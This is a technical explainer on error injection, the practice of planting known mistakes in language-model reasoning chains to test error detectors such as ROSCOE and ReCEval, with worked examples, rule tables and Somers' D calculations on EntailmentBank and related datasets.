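# Designing error injection to test detectors of reasoning errors in language models

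## How inserted errors test a detector

Error injection is a method for testing programs that look for mistakes in written reasoning. Researchers take reasoning they believe is sound, insert a known mistake, and check whether the program detects it. Most of this reasoning comes from large language models, which often write out intermediate steps before they answer a problem in mathematics, logic or science. People who read those steps to decide whether to trust the answer need a way to tell bad steps from good ones, as do developers who use automatic scores of the steps to train models and to choose between candidate answers.

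### Reasoning chains and right answers

A reasoning chain is the series of written steps that leads from a problem to an answer. Its writer may be a person or a model. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, treat a chain as an informal proof, in which each step should make a valid inference and bring the answer closer. One of their examples comes from EntailmentBank, a dataset of short deductive problems with correct chains attached. The problem text states that the moon is a kind of moon, that Earth is a kind of planet, that moons orbit planets and that gravity causes orbits. It then asks what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. The correct chain has two steps, which break down like this:

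| Step | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moons orbit planets | given fact |
| 1 | Earth is a kind of planet | given fact |
| 1 | so the Moon orbits Earth | intermediate conclusion |
| 2 | Gravity causes orbits | given fact |
| 2 | so gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth | final conclusion |

A given fact is a statement that the chain copies from the problem text. An intermediate conclusion is a statement that is not in the problem text and that the chain derives on the way to the answer.

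A reasoning chain can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In a case from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a model wrote 26,047 where it should have obtained 25,913. The problem then called for the smaller of −69 and 88 times that number minus 96. Both numbers give −69, so the final answer was correct. A model can also work around an error without correcting it in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment with errors planted in the models' own reasoning on grade-school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models of the R1 family left the planted error uncorrected but still gave the correct answer. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%.

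Such chains are not rare. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), cites a figure from ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. Invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on its olympiad-level problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three small open models had flawed reasoning. The paper counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, so a different cutoff would give a different share.

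It is hard to say whether newer models do better, because a count of flawed chains of reasoning is only as reliable as the method used to find them. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) had a language model, Qwen3.6, read maths solutions that ended in the right answer. It approved 61.6% of the solutions from an older generation of models and 94.8% of those from a current one. The increase may reflect real progress, but when the researchers altered one number in the middle of a solution and left the answer unchanged, Qwen3.6 approved 98% of the altered solutions, the same share as for the unaltered ones.

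### Kinds of detector

A detector is any method that scores a chain, or a single step, for errors. The oldest kind in this field measures text similarity. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turns each step and each sentence of the problem into a vector and measures how close the step is to the nearest sentence, because a step that resembles nothing in the problem is suspect. Entailment models classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the Moon chain, such a model would take "moons orbit planets" and "Earth is a kind of planet" as premises and estimate the probability that "the Moon orbits Earth" follows.

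A process reward model (PRM) is a language model with a small extra component that outputs a number for each step. Developers train it on either labels that mark steps as right or wrong or estimates of how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that these are different targets. Researchers can also prompt a general language model to act as a judge and evaluate the whole chain, locate the first wrong step, or assess one step at a time.

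Activation-based detectors use data from inside the model that wrote the reasoning chain. The detector in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) analyses the structure of the internal computation that produced a step, which requires full access to the model.

### Why researchers insert errors

To test these detectors, a researcher needs chains whose faults are already known. If the errors are natural, meaning that the model made them on its own, someone has to find them first. Golovneva and colleagues asked five expert annotators to rate model-written chains, both as a whole and step by step, because the task was too demanding for crowd workers. Natural errors also come in whatever mixture the model produces. A single chain may contain several, and some kinds rarely occur. Repeated steps, for example, were very rare in the grade-school maths chains that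 Prasad and colleagues used, and they blamed this imbalance for a spurious correlation in their results.

When researchers insert an error, they know where it is and what kind it is, and they can make as many as the test requires. Software engineers plant bugs in programs for much the same reason. Inserting errors also lets researchers control them when comparing readers or formats. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning to find which best helps people catch mistakes. They inserted their own errors because natural ones would have differed from one layout to the next.

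### The procedure

Error injection starts with a correct chain of reasoning. Some datasets, such as EntailmentBank, supply these chains. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a stricter source, a program that builds a symbolic chain from rule templates and verifies it. Taşaltı and colleagues started from model-written solutions with the correct final answer. This check is convenient but gives a weaker guarantee, since a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Their three judges rejected between 2% and 10% of the unaltered solutions, and some of those rejections may have been correct.

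The researcher then chooses a kind of fault. Golovneva and colleagues read model outputs, identified nine types of reasoning error, and wrote 12 rules for producing errors in error-free reasoning chains. The fault has to suit the step, since a wrong sum can only be inserted in a step that contains a sum. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision* therefore limits the choice at each step to faults that fit the rule the step applies.

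The researcher also has to choose where in the chain to put the error. A detector that checks only the opening and the ending could find an error in either place without following the argument. To guard against this, Taşaltı and colleagues altered a number between 40% and 70% of the way through each solution, and they skipped any number that also appeared in the question or the answer. In a chain like the one about the Moon, the researcher must also decide whether to alter a given fact or an intermediate conclusion.

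A researcher who inserts an error must also decide whether to change the steps after it. Suppose the first step now ends "so the Moon does not orbit Earth". If the researcher leaves the second step alone, the chain still concludes that gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth, which contradicts the first step. The researcher can instead change all the later steps to agree with the error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* does this by feeding the wrong result into the later steps and recomputing them all with a program. A detector that relies on spotting contradictions will catch the error more easily when the later steps are left unchanged.

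Researchers should also check that each label is correct, because an edit does not always break the reasoning at the intended step. The recomputed chains go through tests, which differ by type of error, to confirm that the altered step is the first invalid one. Lim and colleagues checked by hand that each of their 42 altered chains contained exactly one intended error. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number carried into later steps, so some of their edits may have affected only side remarks. Missing an error in a side remark is a less serious mistake for a judge than accepting a broken derivation.

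Finally, the detector scores both the clean and the faulty versions. The clean ones are as necessary as the faulty ones, because a detector that flags every chain will catch every inserted error. Taşaltı and colleagues made five versions of each of 720 solutions, including an unaltered one, and gave all 3,600 to each judge. The versions of a solution differ only in the edit, so the edit is probably what causes any difference in the verdicts.

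### Wrong steps and useless steps

Inserted errors fall into two families. Prasad and colleagues separate faults of correctness, which make a step wrong, from faults of informativeness, which leave every step true and contribute nothing to the answer. Here is how each could look in the Moon chain, with wording made up for the purpose:

| Fault | What happens to the chain | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Step 1 ends "so comets have tails" | correctness |
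| Negation | Step 1 ends "so the Moon does not orbit Earth" | correctness |
| Swap | "The Moon orbits Earth and Earth is a kind of planet, so moons orbit planets" | correctness |
| Repetition | "The Moon orbits Earth" appears a second time | usefulness |
| Paraphrase | An extra step adds "the Moon travels around Earth" | usefulness |
| Irrelevant content | An extra step adds "daylight is when the sun shines" | usefulness |

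The hallucinated statement in the first row is true of comets, but it still makes the step wrong because the premises don't support it. In the swap, a premise and the conclusion have changed places, so the step infers a rule about all moons from the orbit of one, which isn't enough to establish it.

A detector built for one family of errors can miss the other. Every statement entails itself, so an entailment model should not flag a repeated step. To catch useless steps, Prasad and colleagues measure how much each step, added to the steps before it, helps a language model predict the answer. A repeated step should barely improve the prediction.

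Usefulness is also harder to label. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators of one dataset marked as necessary to an explanation and annotators of another marked as unnecessary. Annotators have less room to disagree about a negated conclusion.

### Somers' D

Most detectors output a number, so researchers need a measure of how well the numbers separate clean chains from faulty ones. Both ROSCOE and ReCEval use Somers' D, a rank correlation defined as

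D = τ(E,S) / τ(E,E)

where S is the detector's score, E is the yes/no label and τ is Kendall's rank correlation. To compute τ, take every possible pair of chains. A pair counts +1 if the two quantities put the chains in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either quantity is tied. The sum, divided by the number of pairs, is τ.

Take six invented scores, from a detector that gives higher numbers to chains it considers sound. Let E be 1 for a clean chain and 0 for a faulty one. (With the opposite coding, D changes sign.)

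| Chain | E | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (clean) | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 (clean) | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 (clean) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 (faulty) | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 (faulty) | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0 (faulty) | 0.2 |

Six chains make 15 pairs. In six of these pairs, both chains have the same label, so the pair counts 0. The other nine each match a clean chain with a faulty one. The clean chain scores higher in eight of them, but in the ninth, clean chain 3 scores below faulty chain 4. That gives τ(E,S) = (8 − 1)/15 = 7/15. Comparing the label with itself gives τ(E,E) = 9/15, since all nine mixed pairs agree. So D = (7/15)/(9/15) = 7/9, or about 0.78.

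Without the division, a perfect detector would get all nine mixed pairs right but have a τ of only 9/15, or 0.6. With one faulty chain among ten, its τ would be only 0.2. Golovneva and colleagues preferred Somers' D to Kendall's τ because ties in the label limit τ in this way. After the division, a perfect detector scores 1 whatever the proportion of faulty chains, and one that ranks at random scores about 0.

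For a yes/no label, D is a rescaled version of the more familiar area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clean chain scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 8/9. If the clean chain scores higher in a share p of the mixed pairs and lower in the remaining 1 − p, then p is the AUC and D = p − (1 − p) = 2·AUC − 1. The equation also holds with ties, because each tie counts as half a pair in both shares. Prasad and colleagues report a D of 0.89 for ReCEval on hallucinations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.945.

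For judges that only accept or reject, D reduces to the acceptance rate on clean chains minus the acceptance rate on faulty ones. V4-Flash, the largest judge that Taşaltı and colleagues tested, accepted 93% of the unaltered solutions. It accepted 18% when only the final answer was wrong, which gives a D of 0.75. When the wrong number was in the middle of the reasoning, it again accepted 93%, so D is 0.

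## Errors made by fixed rules

The easiest way to insert an error is to edit the text by a fixed rule, such as adding "not" to a sentence or duplicating a step. A program can do this to thousands of reasoning chains and record every change. The method comes from research on automatic summaries, where researchers first used it to train a detector rather than to test one.

### Forerunners in summarisation

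A summary can read well and still misreport its source. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC, a classifier that takes a document and one sentence from a summary and decides whether they agree. Labelled examples were scarce, so the researchers made their own by editing sentences. Some edits kept the meaning, such as translating a sentence into another language and back, and these sentences kept the label "consistent". Other edits changed the meaning:

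- An entity or number swap replaces a name or number with a different one from the same document.
- A pronoun swap replaces a gendered pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind, so "his" can become "her" but not "she".
- A negation adds "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb, or removes it if the sentence is already negative.

The researchers also duplicated or deleted random words in the training examples, whatever their label, so that the classifier would tolerate clumsy machine-written text. Because this noise affected both labels, it could not become a shortcut, a surface cue that lets the classifier separate clean from faulty text without checking the content.

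FactCC reached a weighted accuracy of 72.88% on its test set, about 20% above an entailment model, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). It failed on summaries that heavily reword their source. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) says FactCC's performance is limited because the rules can't simulate every kind of factual error.

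*GO FIGURE* (2020) used the same kind of rule to test metrics of factual accuracy. Its intrinsic entity errors take the wrong name from the source document, while its extrinsic entity errors take it from anywhere in the collection. A program that only looks for names missing from the source would catch most extrinsic errors and no intrinsic ones. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) used similar swaps to test the summarisation models themselves, on the principle that a good model should be more likely to generate a correct summary than a corrupted one.

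### ROSCOE's error types and rules

Golovneva and colleagues brought the method to reasoning chains. Their nine error types and 12 rules fit together as follows:

| Error type | Meaning | Rules that insert it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Faulty or unusual grammar | Change a verb's tense, drop a verb or swap words |
| Factuality | Details that don't match the problem text | Negate a step; replace named entities in a step |
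| Hallucination | Information that the problem doesn't give and that is irrelevant or wrong | Insert a random step from another chain |
| Redundancy | Information that may be true but that the answer doesn't need | None |
| Repetition | A step that restates an earlier one | Copy a step |
| Missing step | A gap that prevents the correct answer | Remove a step |
| Coherency | Steps that contradict each other or don't follow a cohesive story | Shuffle the steps; swap two steps |
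| Commonsense | Missing general knowledge, such as the number of inches in a foot | Number and operation rules |
| Arithmetic | A wrong calculation | Number and operation rules |

Four rules shuffle all the numbers in a reasoning chain, shuffle all its operations, replace one number or replace one operation. The researchers don't match each rule to a single error type, and they also use the rules to imitate false details about the objects in a problem.

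The paper is inconsistent about whether hallucination is one of the inserted errors. One table in its appendix leaves hallucination unmarked in the column for inserted errors, although Prasad and colleagues report results for it on the same data. The rest of the appendix shows that it was inserted, since it describes the rule and gives separate results for it on five datasets. The table also leaves missing steps and coherency unmarked, though both have rules.

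Golovneva and colleagues applied the rules to six datasets, altering half of the chains and leaving the others clean:

| Dataset | Content | Rules with reported results |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Deductive science problems | 8 |
| ProofWriter | Logic puzzles with stated facts and rules | 8 |
| EQASC | Explanations of answers to commonsense questions | 6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 11 |
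| AQUA | Algebra word problems | 11 |
| ASDIV | Arithmetic problems solved in one equation | 4 |

The numbers differ because not every rule suits every chain. A one-equation solution has no steps to reorder, for example.

### The rules applied to one chain

In ROSCOE's version of EntailmentBank, each statement is its own step, so the Moon chain has five:

1. Moons orbit planets.
2. Earth is a kind of planet.
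3. Therefore the Moon orbits Earth.
4. Gravity causes orbits.
5. Therefore gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are given facts, so a rule that picked a step at random would alter a given fact three times in five.

Negation can turn step 2 into "Earth is not a kind of planet", which is certainly wrong because it contradicts the problem text. Negating step 3 is also certain to produce an error, because the premises establish the opposite. But negation doesn't always make a true statement false, since "some moons are icy" and "some moons are not icy" can both be true. The rule also leaves a trace, the word "not". If the altered step is a given fact, the problem also contains a sentence that is identical except for that word. The word alone is a weaker clue in ProofWriter, where the problems already include facts such as "The cow is not big."

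The hallucination rule might insert "comets' orbits are elliptical" into the Moon chain. The damage depends on where the statement goes. In Golovneva and colleagues' published scheme, the foreign step comes after the last one, so the original argument is intact and the addition is merely irrelevant. Prasad and colleagues give an example from the same data in which the foreign statement replaces a given fact. A remark about comets takes the place of the premise that shape is a property of an object's appearance, so a chain about classifying galaxies no longer supports its conclusion about shape. In both cases the new step contains vocabulary from another problem, and a step that is added rather than substituted also makes the chain longer.

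ROSCOE has no separate rule for irrelevant content, but adding a step borrowed from elsewhere to the end of a chain has much the same effect. If the borrowed statement is true, nothing in the altered Moon chain is false, so whether the chain is "wrong" depends on whether the researcher counts useless steps as errors. The added step leaves the same traces as an added hallucination.

Replacing an entity can turn step 2 into "Mars is a kind of planet", which is true but breaks the argument, because step 3 needs a premise about Earth. The same replacement in step 3 gives "the Moon orbits Mars", which is false. A simple search for words that don't occur in the problem would find "Mars", but it would miss a replacement name taken from the problem text.

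If the rule swaps steps 1 and 2, the chain states that Earth is a kind of planet, that moons orbit planets, and that the Moon therefore orbits Earth. This reasoning is as sound as the original, but it is labelled as faulty. Swapping steps 2 and 3 puts a conclusion before one of its premises, which is a poor order but adds no false statement. Both swaps change only the order of the steps, so a detector that flags the first has probably learned the order in which the dataset usually lists its facts.

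"Swap" means different things in different papers, so their results for swap errors are not comparable. FactCC and the other work on summaries replace one name, pronoun or number with another. ROSCOE swaps the positions of two whole steps, and its grammar rule also swaps single words. The tests by Prasad and colleagues swap a premise with a conclusion, as in the earlier example.

Copying a step leaves the argument sound. The trace is an exact duplicate, which a program can find by comparing strings.

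Other rules also produce doubtful labels. Changing the plus sign in 2 + 2 = 4 to a multiplication sign leaves the equation true. Removing step 1 from the Moon chain leaves a gap that readers can fill from the problem text. Prasad and colleagues excluded missing steps from their tests, mainly because these are hard to judge without a correct chain to compare them with. They also excluded grammar errors, which don't necessarily affect correctness.

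### How ROSCOE scores a chain

ROSCOE consists of 18 scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. Many of them compare the vectors for steps and sentences, called embeddings, by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The alignment of a step with the problem is

alignment = (1 + highest cosine similarity between the step and any problem sentence) / 2

Faithfulness-Step is the average alignment over all steps. In the Moon chain, the three given facts match sentences in the problem exactly, so each has an alignment of 1. If the two conclusions each have a highest similarity of 0.8, their alignments are 0.9 and the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/5 = 0.96. Replacing step 2 with a remark about comets that has a similarity of 0.2 lowers that step's alignment to 0.6 and the average to 0.88. The score falls because the new text is unlike the problem, whether or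 not the inference is valid.

Informativeness-Chain applies the same formula to the whole chain and the whole problem, each as a single vector. Repetition-Step compares the steps with one another:

repetition = (1 − highest cosine similarity between two steps) / 2

An exact copy has a similarity of 1, so the score is 0.

ROSCOE uses an entailment model to measure contradiction. Self-Consistency is 1 minus the highest probability that any two steps contradict each other. Source-Consistency is calculated the same way, but compares each step with each sentence of the problem. A single contradiction is therefore enough for a low score: if the entailment model gives "Earth is not a kind of planet" a 0.98 probability of contradicting the problem, Source-Consistency is at most 0.02. ROSCOE also uses a grammar classifier and measures how predictable the text is to GPT-2, an early language model.

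Golovneva and colleagues calculated some scores by comparing each chain with a correct one (reference-based) and others without a correct chain (reference-free). For inserted errors, only the reference-free results are informative, because the correct chain is the same chain before the error was inserted, so any difference between the two texts reveals the edit. With the correct chain, even ROUGE-L, an older metric that measures word overlap, reached a Somers' D of 1.000 on all six datasets.

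### ROSCOE's results on inserted errors

These results date from 2022, before language-model judges and PRMs became common detectors. They are now mainly useful as evidence about the rules.

The best reference-free D was 0.955 on EntailmentBank (for negation), 1.000 on EQASC (for repetition) and 0.788 on ProofWriter (for grammar errors). The best older text metric on EntailmentBank was PRISM, which uses a paraphrase model and reached 0.453 (for hallucination). Each figure is a maximum over several scores and several rules, and the maxima come from different errors, so comparing them shows little about how well the metrics detect any one kind of error.

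The detailed results for EntailmentBank are more useful. For each rule, the table below gives the highest D among the scores in each group. "Ordinary" embeddings come from two existing models, and "fine-tuned" ones come from a model the researchers trained further on reasoning chains. The last column covers the contradiction, grammar and predictability scores, which don't use these embeddings.

| Rule | Older text metrics | ROSCOE, ordinary embeddings | ROSCOE, fine-tuned embeddings | ROSCOE, other scores |
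|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a step | 0.391 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.199 |
| Hallucination | 0.453 | 0.786 | 0.851 | 0.403 |
| Grammar error | 0.279 | 0.280 | 0.752 | 0.604 |
| Remove a step | 0.358 | 0.161 | 0.437 | 0.151 |
| Shuffle steps | 0.365 | 0.171 | 0.937 | 0.150 |
| Swap two steps | 0.229 | 0.038 | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| Negate a step | 0.257 | 0.524 | 0.955 | 0.860 |
| Replace entities | 0.194 | 0.170 | 0.300 | 0.365 |

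Errors were easiest to detect when the rule that made them left obvious traces. Ordinary embeddings detected copied steps well and hallucinations less well. Contradiction scores detected negation well. Replaced entities were the hardest to detect, and the grammar classifier had the highest D on them, 0.365. It was also the best on EQASC, with 0.722. A grammar classifier doesn't check facts, so the replacements probably made the sentences read badly. FactCC's noise would have weakened this cue by adding clumsy text to clean sentences too.

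EQASC also shows how chain length can expose errors made by a fixed rule. Both repetition scores had a D of 1.000 there for copied steps but −1.000 for removed steps, which means that every chain with a missing step scored better than every clean chain. This is probably because EQASC chains are very short. The paper's example has two steps, and once one is removed, the other has nothing to repeat. Reversing the sign would give a perfect detector of missing steps that measured only length.

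Chains with copied steps were harder to separate from clean ones on other datasets because some clean chains also contain steps that resemble each other. Golovneva and colleagues attribute ROSCOE's lower results on ProofWriter to step order. A correct chain can combine the stated facts and rules in different orders, which makes it difficult to judge the steps in sequence. On ProofWriter, D for swapped steps was at most 0.246, even with fine-tuned embeddings.

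The researchers also inserted one, two or three errors per chain in EntailmentBank and MATH. ROSCOE's alignment and similarity scores correlated consistently with the number of errors, whereas the older metrics' correlations were low and fluctuated. They also found that a threshold can work on one dataset and fail on another.

### Training and testing on the same rules

The fine-tuned embeddings have a serious weakness as evidence because the same 12 rules produced the faulty chains for both training and testing. Golovneva and colleagues trained the embeddings on groups of three texts: a problem, its correct chain and a faulty version of that chain. Training moved the correct chain's vector towards the problem's vector and the faulty chain's vector away from it.

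The overlap is closest for Informativeness-Chain. That score depends only on the cosine similarity between the whole chain and the whole problem, which training raised for clean chains and lowered for faulty ones. The researchers also selected the version of the model with the largest gap between clean and faulty chains on this similarity in a validation set. Informativeness-Chain produced the 0.955 for negation and the fine-tuned results for shuffled and swapped steps. The test problems were separate from the training problems, so the model hadn't memorised the answers, but the test measured how well it recognised the kinds of edits it had trained on. The paper describes its scores as unsupervised, which is misleading for this one.

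The paper also repeats the tests with two ordinary embedding models, one of them the same model before fine-tuning, and the main results hardly change. On EntailmentBank, the best D in ROSCOE's alignment and similarity groups is between 0.901 and 0.919 with ordinary embeddings. On MATH and AQUA, the best result with ordinary embeddings is slightly higher than the best with fine-tuned ones.

The breakdown by rule weakens this reply considerably. On EntailmentBank, results with ordinary models exceed 0.9 only for copied steps, where fine-tuning makes almost no difference. For shuffled steps, the D of Informativeness-Chain falls from 0.937 with the fine-tuned model to 0.068 with one ordinary model and −0.019 with the other. For swapped steps, it falls from 0.672 to about 0.02 with both. For negation, it falls from 0.955 to 0.524 or 0.040, depending on the model. The score also drops on MATH,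 from 0.757 to 0.089 at best for a randomly replaced operation.

Some of ROSCOE's success does not depend on this training. Ordinary embeddings detected hallucinations with a D of 0.786, and the entailment model reached 0.860 on negation without the fine-tuned embeddings. But the results for step order depend almost entirely on fine-tuning. They are also the weakest evidence of error detection, since a reordered chain can still be sound.

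On ASDIV, fine-tuning raised the best D in the alignment and similarity groups from 0.515 to 0.879. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that seeing the altered equations in training helped the model learn how equations relate to problems. The model may also have learned what the alterations look like, and a test that uses the same rules can't distinguish between these explanations. A stricter design would hold out rules as well as problems, for example by fine-tuning on 11 rules and testing on the twelfth.

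## Errors in given facts compared with errors in intermediate conclusions

Golovneva and colleagues wrote rules that can alter any step of a reasoning chain, whether it states a given fact or an intermediate conclusion. Prasad and colleagues later argued that this difference matters. In EntailmentBank, a detector can find an altered given fact by comparing the chain with the problem text, without judging any inference. Prasad and colleagues called the existing set of faulty chains EB-regular and built a second set, EB-challenge, with errors in intermediate conclusions.

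### Copied sentences in EntailmentBank

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents EntailmentBank, a dataset built from 1,840 grade-school science questions. For each question, a trained annotator drew a proof tree whose leaves are known facts, mostly from a collection of science sentences. The annotator combined two or more facts into a new sentence that follows from them, then combined that sentence with further facts until the result answered the question. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and a second annotator reviewed every step.

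The average tree contains 7.6 statements, of which 3.2 are conclusions. The other 4.4, or 58%, are facts from the problem text, so when a researcher writes the tree out as a chain, more than half of its statements are copies, as in the Moon chain.

### The overlap shortcut

Many detectors compare the chain with the problem text by counting shared words or measuring embedding similarity. Clean EntailmentBank chains score high because they copy so much of their text from the problem. Altering a copied sentence breaks an exact match, so it lowers the score more than altering an intermediate conclusion, which never matched the problem exactly.

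Prasad and colleagues illustrate this with the Moon chain. They negate one statement at a time and report two scores for each version. The ROSCOE score comes from its similarity group and is presumably Informativeness-Chain, because the group's other score measures repetition.

| Version of the first step | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: "Moon orbits planets and earth is a kind of planet, so moon orbits earth" | 0.86 | 0.91 |
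| Given fact negated: "earth is not a planet" | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate conclusion negated: "so moon does not orbit earth" | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Both edits add one "not" and make the step invalid. ROSCOE's score drops by 0.62 for the given fact but by 0.19 for the conclusion. ReCEval's score, which measures how well a step's conclusion follows from its premises, drops by 0.70 for the given fact and 0.66 for the conclusion. Inserting foreign text as a hallucination in a chain about classifying galaxies gives a similar result. ROSCOE's score falls from 0.89 to 0.31 when the foreign text replaces a given fact and to 0.58 when it replaces an intermediate conclusion. ReCEval's score falls from 0.84 to 0.18 and 0.22, respectively.

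These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because ROSCOE still gives the clean chain the highest score in both, and Somers' D depends only on rank. The smaller drop matters because D also compares chains from different problems. A faulty chain that scores 0.67 is more likely than one that scores 0.24 to outrank a clean chain for another problem, but two examples can't show how often this happens.

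Results from ROSCOE's other datasets also fit the overlap argument. The word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 had a D of 0.41 for hallucinations in EntailmentBank but only 0.15 in MATH, where most steps are new calculations rather than copies. Chain length could also contribute to this gap, since one foreign step changes less of a long chain.

In some tasks, the problem text contains little to check an explanation against. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used faulty explanations of moral scenarios, each of which paired an image with a short sentence. Many of the inserted hallucinations were invented visual details, which the sentence neither stated nor contradicted. The researchers therefore did not use ROSCOE's Source-Consistency to check the hallucinations and relied on human annotators and a model that could see the image.

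A model that misquotes a given fact has made a real mistake, and comparing the chain with the problem is the obvious and legitimate way to catch it. But a high D on such errors is no evidence that the detector can judge an inference.

### How EB-challenge differs

Prasad and colleagues insert each error into the proof tree before writing the tree out as text, so they know which statements are intermediate conclusions and which premises each one depends on. Each faulty chain contains one error.

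| Error | EB-regular | EB-challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Negates any step | Negates an intermediate conclusion |
| Hallucination | Takes text from another problem | Replaces an intermediate conclusion with an irrelevant sentence supplied for the same problem |
| Swap | Exchanges the positions of two steps | Exchanges an intermediate conclusion with its premises |
| Repetition | Copies any step | Repeats an intermediate conclusion |
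| Paraphrase | Not included | Adds a reworded copy of a statement |
| Irrelevant content | Not included | Adds a true sentence that doesn't help to solve the problem |

The irrelevant sentences used for hallucinations are distractors. One version of the EntailmentBank task mixes 15 to 20 of them with the relevant facts to make the problem harder. They share more vocabulary with the problem than sentences from elsewhere would. In the galaxy chain, the altered step keeps the premise that shape is a property of an object's appearance, but now ends "so classification is a kind of process". Both statements are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first, so a detector that only checks whether each statement is true would accept the step.

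The researchers insert a repetition by making an intermediate conclusion its own premise, so the chain derives the same statement twice. They use a language model to paraphrase, for example changing "a kind of place" to "a sort of location".

A proof tree with one step has no intermediate conclusion, because its single inference produces the answer. Half of EntailmentBank's trees have one or two steps. The ReCEval paper doesn't explain how EB-challenge treats one-step trees or report how many chains the set contains.

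### How ReCEval scores a chain

ReCEval first splits each step into claims, using a program that finds the subject, verb and object of each clause. It uses words such as "so" and "because" to help separate the premises from the conclusion.

The entailment score of step i is

E(i) = P(the premises of step i entail its conclusion)

An entailment model estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A conclusion that is consistent with its premises but does not follow from them gets a low score, so unsupported statements count as errors.

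The contradiction score is

C(i) = 1 − max P(r contradicts the conclusion of step i)

where r is any sentence of the problem or the conclusion of any earlier step. As with ROSCOE's contradiction scores, one clear contradiction brings the result close to 0.

The other two scores use pointwise information, which measures how much a text x helps a language model predict a text y:

PVI(x → y) = log g[x](y) − log g′(y)

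Here g[x](y) is the probability that the model assigns to y after reading x, and g′(y) is the probability that a second model assigns to y without x. Prasad and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the words of y, so that long sentences are not at a disadvantage. The support score of a step is the PVI from its premises to its conclusion. People often leave out an obvious premise, and the support score tolerates this better than the entailment score does, because a language model can still predict the conclusion.

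Information gain measures whether a step helps to reach the answer:

G(i) = log g[earlier steps and step i](answer) − log g[earlier steps](answer)

Suppose the model gives the answer an average probability of 0.2 per word before a step and 0.4 after it. The gain is log 0.4 − log 0.2 = log 2, or about 0.69. If the next step only repeats the last one and the probability stays at 0.4, the gain is 0. The main tests include only the two steps immediately before step i as earlier steps.

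For each of the four scores, a chain's score is the lowest of its steps' scores, so one low-scoring step gives the whole chain a low score, however many good steps it has. If the two steps of the Moon chain had entailment scores of 0.95 and 0.91, the chain's entailment score would be 0.91.

ReCEval can miss a misquoted fact because it compares conclusions, but not premises, with the problem text. Suppose the problem says "Earth is a kind of planet" and a model writes "Moons orbit planets and Earth is the largest planet, so the Moon orbits Earth." The conclusion follows as well as it did with the correct fact, so the entailment score stays high. The conclusion also contradicts nothing in the problem, so the contradiction score stays high too. A detector that compared the quoted fact with the original sentence would catch the error.

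### Results for wrong steps

The table below gives Somers' D on EB-regular, then on EB-challenge. ROSCOE's alignment and similarity groups use the embeddings that Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned, and its logical inference group uses an entailment model to find contradictions.

| Detector | Hallucination | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.41 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.06 → 0.13 |
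| BERTScore (embeddings of words) | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.17 → 0.07 |
| PRISM (paraphrase model) | 0.45 → 0.27 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.16 → 0.08 |
| ROSCOE alignment (SA) | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.92 → 0.40 | 0.61 → 0.22 |
| ROSCOE similarity (SS) | 0.51 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| ROSCOE logical inference (LI) | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.91 → 0.82 | −0.05 → 0.16 |
| ReCEval correctness | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.64 → 0.39 |

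On EB-regular, ReCEval is only slightly ahead of the best ROSCOE group for each error. On EB-challenge, it leads clearly on hallucinations and swaps, but only by 0.06 on negation, where ROSCOE's contradiction scores still work well. ReCEval's result for swaps is also considerably lower than on EB-regular.

The row for ReCEval combines three scores, because Prasad and colleagues report the best one for each error, as they do for ROSCOE. Their separate results for EB-challenge show how different these scores are:

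| ReCEval score | Hallucination | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Support (PVI) | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Contradiction | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

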